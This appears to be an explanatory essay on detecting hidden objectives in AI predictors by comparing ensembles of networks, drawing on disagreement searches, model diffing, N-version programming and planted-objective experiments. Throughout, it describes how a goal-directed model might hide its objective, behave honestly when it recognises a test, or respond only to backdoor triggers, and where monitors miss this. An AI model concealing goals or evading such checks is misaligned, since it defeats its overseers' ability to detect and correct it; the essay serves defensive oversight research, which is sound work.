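Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x)

The sum covers all networks except j, and Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to the original label. The first two terms therefore push network j's prediction away from those of the others. The last term raises the output of an internal unit, n, that earlier inputs left inactive, so the search explores different parts of the networks. The λs set the relative weights of the terms. At each step, the gradient shows which small changes to the input would increase the total fastest.

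Pei and colleagues restricted these changes to keep the inputs realistic. In most of the image experiments, the program could only brighten or darken the whole picture. In others, it could add small black rectangles that resembled dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it could add but not remove entries in the file that lists an app's permissions and components, so that the app would keep working.

They tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets. Starting from 2,000 inputs, the program found 789 to 2,000 disagreements per network, and finding one took about a second on a laptop. For example, a driving network correctly steered left on one road scene but steered right, into a guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. The counts may exaggerate the variety of faults, because tiny changes to one such picture produce many more disagreements with the same cause.

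The search took longer when the networks were more alike. It took 257 steps on average for two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by 10,000 images, and 616 when the sets differed by 100. When the sets differed by a single image, the search found nothing in 1,000 steps. A hidden objective could make the search even harder, because a gradient is useful only if disagreement grows gradually. If a network's answer changes only when an exact cue is present, small steps towards the cue don't increase the disagreement.

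Pei and colleagues also used disagreements to find mislabelled training data. They trained one digit classifier on correct labels and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. They then constructed images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, and searched for the training images most similar to them. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. They already knew which network was faulty and which digits to examine, but an operator who had found a suspicious disagreement could use the same approach.

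Maximum discrepancy competition again uses screening, this time on real photographs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, ran 11 image classifiers on 168,000 photographs from Flickr. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they selected the 30 photographs on which the two labels differed most, counting "Chihuahua" and "watermelon" as further apart than two breeds of dog. They required both classifiers to give their labels a probability of at least 0.8 and excluded unnatural images. People then had to check only 1,650 photographs, and a larger pool would not have increased this number.

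Exactly one network was right on 53.5% of these photographs, and both were wrong on 13.6%. Both were right on the remaining 32.9%, so about a third of the strongest disagreements involved no mistake. This can happen when a photograph contains two objects and the question therefore has more than one correct answer. Asking predictors precisely worded questions should largely avoid this problem.

The confidence filter would be harder to adopt. On the water plant question, the sound predictors give "no harm" a probability of 0.70, while the fifth predictor gives it 0.98. Because the sound predictors fall below 0.8, a filter with that minimum would discard the question despite this disagreement.

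*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) has since applied the method to eight language models, with people judging the answers. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applies it to reward models.

### Searching with written questions

A program can't change a word by 1% the way it can make a picture 1% darker, so searches on language models often have a model write many questions and keep those that the compared networks answer differently.

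Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three models write requests that set two values against each other, using 150,000 pairs of values. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph that promises a 50% cost saving without caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the scores for each value and taking the larger of the two.

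Most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests. Many of these disagreements were evidence of unclear rules rather than faulty models. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and automated judges flagged the answers of all five OpenAI models as actual or possible violations of it on 1.1% of random requests and 5.1% of requests where those models strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that requests with strong disagreement often exposed contradictions or ambiguities in the specification. Cases where one model disagreed with at least nine of the other eleven were more useful for finding faults in a model, and they revealed clear misalignment.

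The choice of question writer also limits the search. Safety measures blocked many attempts to write dangerous requests, so the dataset contained few that posed real biological or chemical risks. An operator should not rely on the ensemble's own members to write the questions, because a goal-directed member could leave out those that would reveal its goal.

An automated auditor adds feedback to this process. The auditor is a language model that writes questions, reads the networks' answers, and writes variations on the questions they disagreed on most. If each round made a revealing question ten times more likely, six rounds could turn a one-in-a-million chance into near certainty. But if questions close to a revealing one produce no more disagreement than others, the auditor can only guess. In automated red-teaming, a related technique, a model writes prompts intended to elicit harmful answers.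 Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts helped divide computation among several such models.

Other tools start with ordinary prompts and look for patterns in how two models answer them. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped similar descriptions. The language model then summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". The researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

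The method worked on a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis about harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but it identified the right model every time. The method failed on a model that others had fine-tuned to assume, without mentioning it, that the user was a woman. This assumption could affect the answers to only a few of the prompts, and the tools instead reported side effects of fine-tuning, such as shorter answers.

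Kempf and colleagues propose judging a finding by whether it holds on new prompts, is interesting, and is neither too specific nor too vague. Measuring disagreement word by word did poorly on the last criterion because it mostly revealed differences in formatting. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, also found differences in formatting, specialised vocabulary and syntax. An operator who ranked questions by such measures alone might have to read thousands of differences in style before reaching one that mattered.

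### Why the largest disagreements mislead

A search selects for large disagreements whatever their cause, including ordinary error. Suppose the difference between two sound predictors' log-odds follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest difference in a million questions will usually be about 2.5, so one predictor's odds of harm will be about 12 times the other's. A search that constructs questions can find errors even more effectively, because it can combine words that never appeared together in either predictor's training data.

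A search for large disagreements is especially likely to turn up questions with impossible conditions, because training does not penalise any answer to them. In the earlier example of a valve that is both fully open and fully shut, answers of 0.9 and 0.1 give a log-odds gap of 4.4. The search would rank this harmless disagreement above the one at the water plant, where the gap is 3.04.

The operator can exclude such questions by having every predictor estimate the condition's probability and discarding the question if all the estimates are extremely low. Requiring all of them to be low prevents one goal-directed predictor from removing a revealing question by giving its condition an extremely low probability. Some impossible conditions will still get through if a predictor overestimates their probability.

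### Filtering for plausibility, repetition and harm

A plausibility filter can be based on how the predictors will be used. If ordinary code writes the guardrail's questions from a fixed template, the search needs to vary only the details, such as the chemical, the dose and the state of each valve. A template with six details and ten values for each allows a million questions, few enough to ask them all. If the questions are free text, the operator can start from recorded questions and change one detail at a time. Scoring questions by how common their wording is would be riskier, because an unusual phrase might be the cue that the search needs to find.

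The operator can then reword each question while keeping its meaning. Suppose a disagreement caused by odd wording returns in 20% of rewordings, and one caused by the substance of the question returns in 90%. If the rewordings are independent, a disagreement caused by wording will return in all four of four rewordings 0.16% of the time, and one caused by substance 66% of the time. However, a hidden objective might depend on particular words, as the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted depended on a trigger phrase. When rewording removes a large disagreement, the operator should restore the original words one at a time to find which one matters, instead of discarding the case immediately.

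Relevance to harm is the most useful filter for a guardrail. A change in estimated risk from 0.30 to 0.20 makes no difference if the guardrail blocks both. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires a predictor to underestimate risk on many related questions, which suggests searching for groups of questions instead of single ones. The operator could choose a harmful event, write questions about the steps that lead to it, and measure how far each predictor leans towards allowing them:

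Lᵢ = (1/m) × Σ [log-odds of the other members' median − log-odds of predictor i]

The sum covers all m questions in the group. If ordinary errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average over 25 questions has a standard deviation of 0.1. A consistent lean of 0.4 would then stand out in the average but not on any single question. Related questions can share an innocent error, such as a missing theory, so a large lean is a reason to investigate further, not proof of a hidden objective.

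### When the input looks like a test

All of these searches rely on a goal-directed member revealing itself when it receives the right question, but it might answer honestly whenever a question looks like a test. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can increasingly detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

If the member recognised 99% of test questions as tests, the three million random questions needed earlier would become 300 million, and if it recognised all of them, no number would be enough. Methods that construct strange inputs make tests easier to recognise, so realistic inputs help to avoid recognition as well as meaningless questions.

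Searching can still work if the member sometimes misclassifies test questions as real use. A search that rewards disagreement will favour those questions, because only they reveal a difference. With access to the weights, the operator could use gradients to look for them directly, provided the member's behaviour changes gradually as a question looks more like real use.

The Scientist AI predictor keeps no memory between questions, which is an advantage over an agent here. Even if an operator had asked a thousand similar questions, the predictor would have to detect a test from a single one. A question copied from the plant's records might contain no sign that it was a test.

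Some cues are impossible to copy. In Hubinger and others' experiment, models changed their behaviour according to the date, which an operator can easily falsify in a question. A network could instead change its behaviour only when given a detailed account of some event that has not yet happened. The operator might not know which event to invent, and an invented account might not be convincing.

The operator can avoid having to imitate real use by recording the main predictor's answers during normal operation and putting the same questions to the other members later. Even if those members recognise the check, a sound one will still give an honest answer to compare with the recorded one. If the guardrail consults every member before any dangerous action, each of those real questions is also a test. A member that behaved well under testing would then have reason to answer honestly in use, but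 the search would not reveal its objective.

Comparing the networks' internal activity might reveal something their answers do not. Kempf and colleagues think access to a model's internals could plausibly have exposed the hidden assumption about the user's gender. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares internal features across models with different designs, without specifying in advance what to look for. It presents the method as a first step that needs rigorous validation. If one member had a feature that responded to signs of testing and the others did not, the operator would know which member to examine, even if all five had given the same answers.

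## How often would disagreement catch a hidden goal, and how often would it mislead?

A comparison of networks can be judged as a test by its detection power and its false alarm rate. Detection power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when a hidden objective is present, and the false alarm rate is the probability that it raises one when none is present. An operator can increase detection power by treating smaller disagreements as alarms, but this also increases the false alarm rate.

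### The chance of a mixed ensemble

Comparison can expose a hidden objective only in a mixed ensemble, which has both goal-directed and sound members. If each of K runs independently produces a goal-directed network with probability p, all K networks are goal-directed with probability pᴷ, and none is with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of a mixture is what remains:

P(mixed) = 1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

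| Members | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 18% | 50% | 18% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 41% | 94% | 41% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | Over 99.9% | 88% | 18% |

The figures for p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 are the same, but they mean different things. With five members and p = 0.1, nearly all the unmixed ensembles consist of sound networks, so there is nothing to detect. In 80% of the mixed ones, a single goal-directed member stands out from the sound majority. At p = 0.9, nearly all the unmixed ensembles consist of goal-directed networks, and comparison misses every one. In 80% of the mixed ones, a single sound member disagrees with the rest, and an operator who trusted the majority would blame it.

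An operator may instead rely on one main predictor and use the others to check it. If the main predictor is goal-directed, at least one of the other K − 1 members is sound with probability 1 − pᴷ⁻¹. For five members, this is 99.99% when p is 0.1, 94% when p is 0.5 and 34% when p is 0.9. When p is 0.01, even a single checker is sound 99% of the time. So if hidden objectives are rare and independent, two networks are almost as good as five for noticing that something is wrong. The other three mainly help to show which network differs from the rest.

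All of this assumes independent runs. Let c be the probability that a shared cause, such as a pattern in the data, makes every run goal-directed, and let p now be the probability for each run when there is no such cause. However many checkers the operator has, a goal-directed main predictor has a sound checker with probability at most

(1 − c)p / [c + (1 − c)p]

The denominator is the total probability that the main predictor is goal-directed, and the numerator is the part that comes from an accident in its own run. Here is the limit when p is 0.01:

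| Chance of a shared cause (c) | Highest possible chance of a sound checker |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 8% |

Even if a shared cause is only as likely as an accident in a single run, it halves the power of the comparison, and adding members doesn't restore it. The developer also can't easily estimate c from experience, because a shared cause makes the networks agree and so leaves no disagreement to record. Past disagreements do give some idea of p, since accidents in individual runs produce mixed ensembles.

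### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers encountered the problem of shared causes in N-version programming, in which several people or teams write separate programs to the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. Its advocates assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

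They asked students at two universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat, and it produced 241 yes-or-no results for each test. The students worked separately, and the researchers accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran the 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

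Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

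The experiment is strong evidence against multiplying failure rates together, but weaker evidence against comparing programs. In the published counts, when one program failed, another picked at random also failed about 1.8% of the time. This is about 36 times the rate expected of independent programs, but comparing the two would still have exposed at least 98% of the failures. On every test, at least 19 of the 27 programs agreed with the reference, so comparing all 27 would have exposed every failure that the reference could reveal.

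The choice of checker mattered a great deal, however. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of those tests too. An operator who had used the second program to check the first might have discovered none of its failures, even though the two programs came from different universities.

Knight and Leveson suggest that shared faults may have been common partly because testing had already removed many of the faults that were not shared. An ensemble of networks could be filtered in the same way. If a developer trains many networks, discards any that disagree with the rest, and keeps five that agree, this removes idiosyncratic objectives but keeps shared ones. The later agreement of those five is therefore weak evidence that they are sound.

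Some safety-critical systems compared programs without needing to know which one was right. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish railways switched signals to red when two programs disagreed. These responses work because a safe fallback exists and disagreement is rare. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting again with many versions of a program, now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

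### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 answer in 100,000 serves a hidden objective, and that a test of single answers catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of all other answers. Among a million answers, ten serve the objective and the test flags nine of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the others, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct.

| Power | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
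|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1 in 12 |
| 50% | 0.001% | 1 in 3 |
| 90% | 0.0001% | 9 in 10 |

Detecting every distorted answer would barely improve the first result, because nearly all the alarms come from sound answers. A strict test that rarely flags sound answers is far more useful to someone who has to investigate each alarm, even if it misses half of the distorted ones.

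The operator could run a second test on every flagged answer. If it had the same power and false alarm rate as the first, and the two tests made independent mistakes, about one in 13 of the remaining alarms would be correct. But many false alarms would recur, because a predictor that lacks some fact will give the same wrong answer however the operator words the question. If half of the false alarms were of this kind, 5,000 of them would remain after any number of rewordings, and only about one in 620 of the alarms left after the second test would be correct.

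A hidden objective is a property of a network, so the operator can also test whether the network as a whole is goal-directed. If 1% of networks are goal-directed, and the test detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, nearly half of the networks it flags are goal-directed. A test that accurate is hard to build. Any two networks disagree about something, so the test can't rely on a single disagreement and has to combine evidence from many answers.

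### How much sound networks disagree

Researchers who want predictable software have measured disagreement between networks with no obvious faults. They call it *churn* when a retrained network gives different answers from the original. A related term, *predictive multiplicity*, refers to equally good models giving conflicting predictions. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) links this problem to worries about arbitrary decisions.

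In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifier five times on a set of small photographs. Each run was right about 92% of the time, and two runs gave different labels to about 8% of the photographs. Using the same starting weights reduced this to 5.7%, while using the same data order alone made almost no difference. The runs' probabilities also differed considerably, so the disagreements weren't just close calls.

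If an operator treated every such disagreement as an alarm, the false alarm rate would be about 8%. With the same power and base rate as before, about one alarm in 8,900 would be correct.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four network designs. The networks in each group of 50 had the same pretraining and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Only two of the 1,000 networks were significantly less accurate than the best in their group, but networks in the same group gave conflicting diagnoses for 1.2% to 50% of images, depending on the group.

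These shares count an image if even one of the 50 networks disagrees, so a group of five would show less disagreement. They still show how much the false alarm rate depends on the task. It was lowest for blood cell images and highest for breast ultrasound, which has far fewer training images and lower accuracy. All 50 networks also gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images, and comparing them could not have revealed those errors.

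Larger networks disagreed less when they were also more accurate. On breast ultrasound, using a larger version of one design raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger networks were no more accurate and disagreed about as much, although partly on different images. An operator who switches to larger networks should therefore measure their normal disagreement again.

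Language models show similar variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned with different seeds vary significantly in their answers to individual test questions. The models that van der Wal and colleagues pretrained separately also varied in this way.

Reducing churn would reduce false alarms, but some ways of doing so would damage the comparison. Bhojanapalli and colleagues train networks together with a penalty for disagreeing. In an ensemble of predictors, this would train each member on the others' outputs, which could spread a hidden objective or teach the members to conceal its effects. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also add a loss term that rewards confident predictions, which would push a predictor away from a probability of 0.30 even when 0.30 is correct.

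Replacing each member with a small ensemble of its own might not help much either. On scientific datasets, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that deep ensembles did not consistently reduce churn, while methods that resample the training data reduced it every time. Resampling doesn't change the loss, so a predictor could still be trained to predict the correct probability, although each network would train on fewer distinct examples.

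The operator can instead accept the normal level of disagreement and measure it. For instance, they could record the log-odds gap between members on a million routine questions and set the alarm threshold so that the gap exceeded it on only ten. That would give a false alarm rate of about 0.001% on questions of the same kind. The rate could be much higher on unfamiliar questions, where sound networks disagree more. The threshold would also be too high if a member's hidden objective had already widened the gaps on routine questions.

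### When outputs should match bit for bit

Comparisons can be much cleaner in computer security. A compiler is a program that turns human-readable source code into an executable file. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to certain programs and copies the code that does this into new versions of itself. Nobody can find that code by reading the compiler's source code, because it exists only in the executable file.

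David Wheeler's method of diverse double-compiling can expose it:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

The program from step 1 usually differs from the suspect executable, because two compilers translate the same code differently, but it should still behave as the source code specifies. If the suspect executable has not been tampered with, it behaves that way too, so the two should produce identical files when they compile the same source. If compiling involves no randomness and the set-up is otherwise the same, a single mismatched bit shows that something is wrong.

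Step 2 removes the normal variation between sound compilers, so there are almost no false alarms. With networks, some variation remains. The posterior determines the right answer, as the source code does for compilers, but no trained network matches it exactly. Two sound predictors might return 0.29 and 0.31, so the operator has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. Both methods can also miss a flaw that the two systems share. If the unrelated compiler contained the same backdoor as the suspect one, for example, the files would match.

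Repeating a training run with the same seed can produce identical networks, depending on the hardware. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed the starting weights and the data order, runs on ordinary processors produced identical networks. On graphics processors, which developers usually train on, the weights diverged within 100 steps and the finished networks disagreed on 3.7% of photographs. The only cause was tiny variations in how the chips did the arithmetic.

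Repeating the training run exactly would show whether someone had altered a network after training or given a false account of how they trained it. It wouldn't reveal an objective that arose during training, because the repeated run would produce the same objective. To find such an objective, the developer has to change the seed, and then the networks no longer match.

### Reaching what chance would not

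Sound networks disagree so often that the operator needs to look for some feature of a disagreement that ordinary error rarely produces. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose that behaviour shows intention when it reliably produces an outcome that aimless behaviour would almost never produce. They compare this to finding a needle in a haystack. Someone who finds the needle once may be lucky, but someone who finds it every time must have some way of telling when they are getting closer.

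In their example, a point moves along a line, one step left or right at a time. A predictor publishes the probability that the next step will be to the right, and the forecast influences the step. For any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75, the point then moves right with exactly the forecast probability, so the forecast is correct.

Suppose a predictor publishes 0.75 whenever the point is to the left of position 7, 0.25 whenever it is to the right, and 0.5 when it is at position 7. Every forecast is accurate, so an accuracy check finds nothing wrong. Yet the point will spend about 93% of its time within two steps of position 7. If the predictor always published 0.5, a point that started at zero would have only about a 2% chance of being that close after 10,000 steps.

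No single forecast gives the predictor away, since 0.75 is as correct as 0.5. The evidence is in how the forecasts change with the point's position, which always brings it back to the same place. Bengio and colleagues use this to define a predictor with no stake in the outcome. If nothing in the prior or the data distinguishes left from right, the answers should stay the same when someone swaps the two throughout a question. With b(z) as the published probability minus 0.5 at position z, this requires

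b(−z) = −b(z)

A pull towards +7 must therefore come with an equal pull towards −7, so the predictor can't bring the point to +7 from every position on the line.

An operator could try a simple version of this check on a single predictor by inventing two chemical suppliers with identical records, asking for the risk of buying from each, then swapping their names and asking again. A sound predictor should give both suppliers the same risk, apart from small errors. The check wouldn't detect an objective about something that has no equivalent to swap it with, such as the predictor's own continued use. Bengio and colleagues note that a pull towards zero would also pass, because zero is the one position that the swap leaves unchanged. They also warn that it is hard to establish from a predictor's answers alone that it treats both sides alike, because a valid swap has to preserve everything else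 about the world.

### Testing for a consistent direction

Comparing members makes it possible to look for steering without a perfect swap. Suppose the operator suspects that one of five predictors favours a real supplier. The test goes as follows:

1. Name the outcome in advance, here that the plant keeps buying from this supplier.
2. Write questions that bear on the outcome. A low estimate should favour the supplier in half of them, and a high estimate in the other half.
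3. On each question, compare the suspect's answer with the median of the other members' answers, and record whether the difference favours the supplier.
4. Count how many differences do.

If the differences are independent ordinary errors, each has an even chance of favouring the supplier. The probability that at least x out of m do so is

Σ C(m, k) / 2ᵐ, summed from k = x to m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from m. With 40 questions, the probability that 32 or more favour the supplier is about 0.009%, or one in 11,000.

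The balance in step 2 separates steering from general optimism. A predictor that underestimates every risk will favour the supplier on questions about its own chemicals and harm it on questions about a competitor's, so it would score about 20 out of 40. A predictor that served the supplier would have to underestimate the risks of the supplier's chemicals and overestimate those of the competitor's. The average lean used earlier to search groups of questions needs the same balance, and a few extreme answers can dominate it. Counting only the direction of each difference avoids that domination but ignores how large the differences are.

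The test works much better against a strong objective than a weak one. If 80% of a predictor's differences favour the supplier, the number favouring the supplier across 40 questions will reach the threshold of 32 about 59% of the time. With about 65 questions, the operator could raise the detection rate to 90% while keeping the same false alarm rate. If only 55% of the differences favour the supplier, achieving the same rates takes about 2,500 questions. The test would miss an objective that distorts only one crucial answer.

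The operator also has to limit the number of outcomes under suspicion. Testing five predictors for 200 possible outcomes each means 1,000 tests, and the chance that at least one of them reaches 32 out of 40 by luck is about 9%. The operator should therefore retest any positive result with new questions. The operator mustn't reuse the questions that first raised suspicion, because they were selected for answers that looked slanted.

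### Innocent reasons for a consistent lean

A predictor can favour one outcome on many questions without having a hidden objective. Suppose one member never learned that the supplier's chemical thickens in cold weather. That single gap in knowledge will lead it to underestimate the risk of blocked pipes and the cost of repairs, and to overestimate the plant's output. All three errors favour the supplier.

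The calculation above treats the 40 differences as independent, which is rarely true of questions about the same subject. If they have a correlation of just 0.1, they are worth only about eight independent questions:

40 / (1 + 39 × 0.1) ≈ 8.2

A score of 32 or more would then occur by chance about 4% of the time instead of 0.009%. Advocates of N-version programming made the same mistake.

A predictor's training text could also favour the supplier. If much of it comes from the supplier's advertising, and one member gives that advertising more weight than the others do, that member will be too positive about everything the supplier sells. The test compares the suspect with the median of the other four, so if those four had all learned a prejudice against the supplier, the only accurate member would appear to be steering.

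A more demanding test changes which answer serves the suspected goal. The operator asks for the probability that a batch already delivered to the plant is contaminated, and states the rule for accepting it. In half of the questions, the plant will accept the batch if the estimate is below 0.05, and in the other half if it is above 0.05, as might happen if the plant wanted contaminated samples for research. A coin toss decides which rule applies, and the operator mentions this in the question, so the rule carries no information about the batch.

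| Predictor | Estimate if a low number leads to acceptance | Estimate if a high number does |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Lacks a relevant fact | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Steers towards acceptance | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The contamination of a delivered batch can't depend on the rule, so a sound predictor gives the same estimate under both rules, and a predictor that lacks a fact makes the same error under both. A predictor that steers towards acceptance changes its estimate when the rule changes, because under the second rule an accurate estimate already leads to acceptance and it doesn't need to exaggerate.

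A predictor with no hidden goal could also fail this test. The second rule is odd, and a predictor might handle unusual questions badly. It might also copy reports whose authors shaded their estimates to get a decision they wanted. The operator can run the same questions on the other members to see whether the wording alone causes the shift. If all five shift in the same way, the wording could be responsible, or all five could have the same objective. As with any artificial question, a goal-directed predictor might recognise the test and answer honestly.

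### Calibrating the test with planted objectives

Researchers can measure how often the comparison detects a hidden objective by planting known objectives in networks. They could train several ensembles of five predictors, use further training to give one predictor in some of the ensembles an objective, and hand each ensemble to a second team that doesn't know which predictor, if any, has one. The ensembles with no planted objective would let researchers measure false alarms in the same experiment.

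Measuring the test's power precisely takes many ensembles. If the second team finds 18 of 20 planted objectives, the estimated power is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. False alarms on single answers are easier to measure because one ensemble can answer many questions. If the test raises no alarm on 300,000 independent answers from ensembles without a planted objective, the researchers can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.001%. Those ensembles might contain an accidental objective, but any alarms it caused would only make the estimated rate too high.

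The researchers should vary the objective as well as the number of ensembles. A planted preference that distorts one answer in ten is easy to find, but one that distorts only one kind of answer on a particular date may not be. Kempf and colleagues' method, for instance, found one planted tendency and missed another, so its average power across the two would not show how well it detects either one.

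A test that detects one kind of planted model may miss another. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two models to give the same hostile reply to certain questions, but one also learned to produce justifications for the hostility. Tests of internal activity that detected the other model mostly missed this one. Comparing answers with those of a sound model could expose either of them if someone asked the right questions.

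Planting an objective can also make detection look easier than it would be in practice. If researchers make five copies of one network and train an objective into one copy, the other four give identical answers, and any difference comes from the extra training. In a real ensemble, the networks also differ by chance. Researchers should start with separately trained networks, plant the objective in one, and give the others some harmless extra training, so that the planted objective is the only systematic difference. Even then, an objective that arises by accident might affect answers in ways nobody would think to plant.

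Planted tests cannot measure how often ensembles would be mixed in practice, because the researchers choose which members receive the objective. Suppose their experiments show a power of 90% for mixed ensembles. If a shared cause and an accident in one run each have a 1% chance of producing the objective, only about half of goal-directed main predictors will have a sound member to check them. The comparison would then catch about 45% of goal-directed main predictors.
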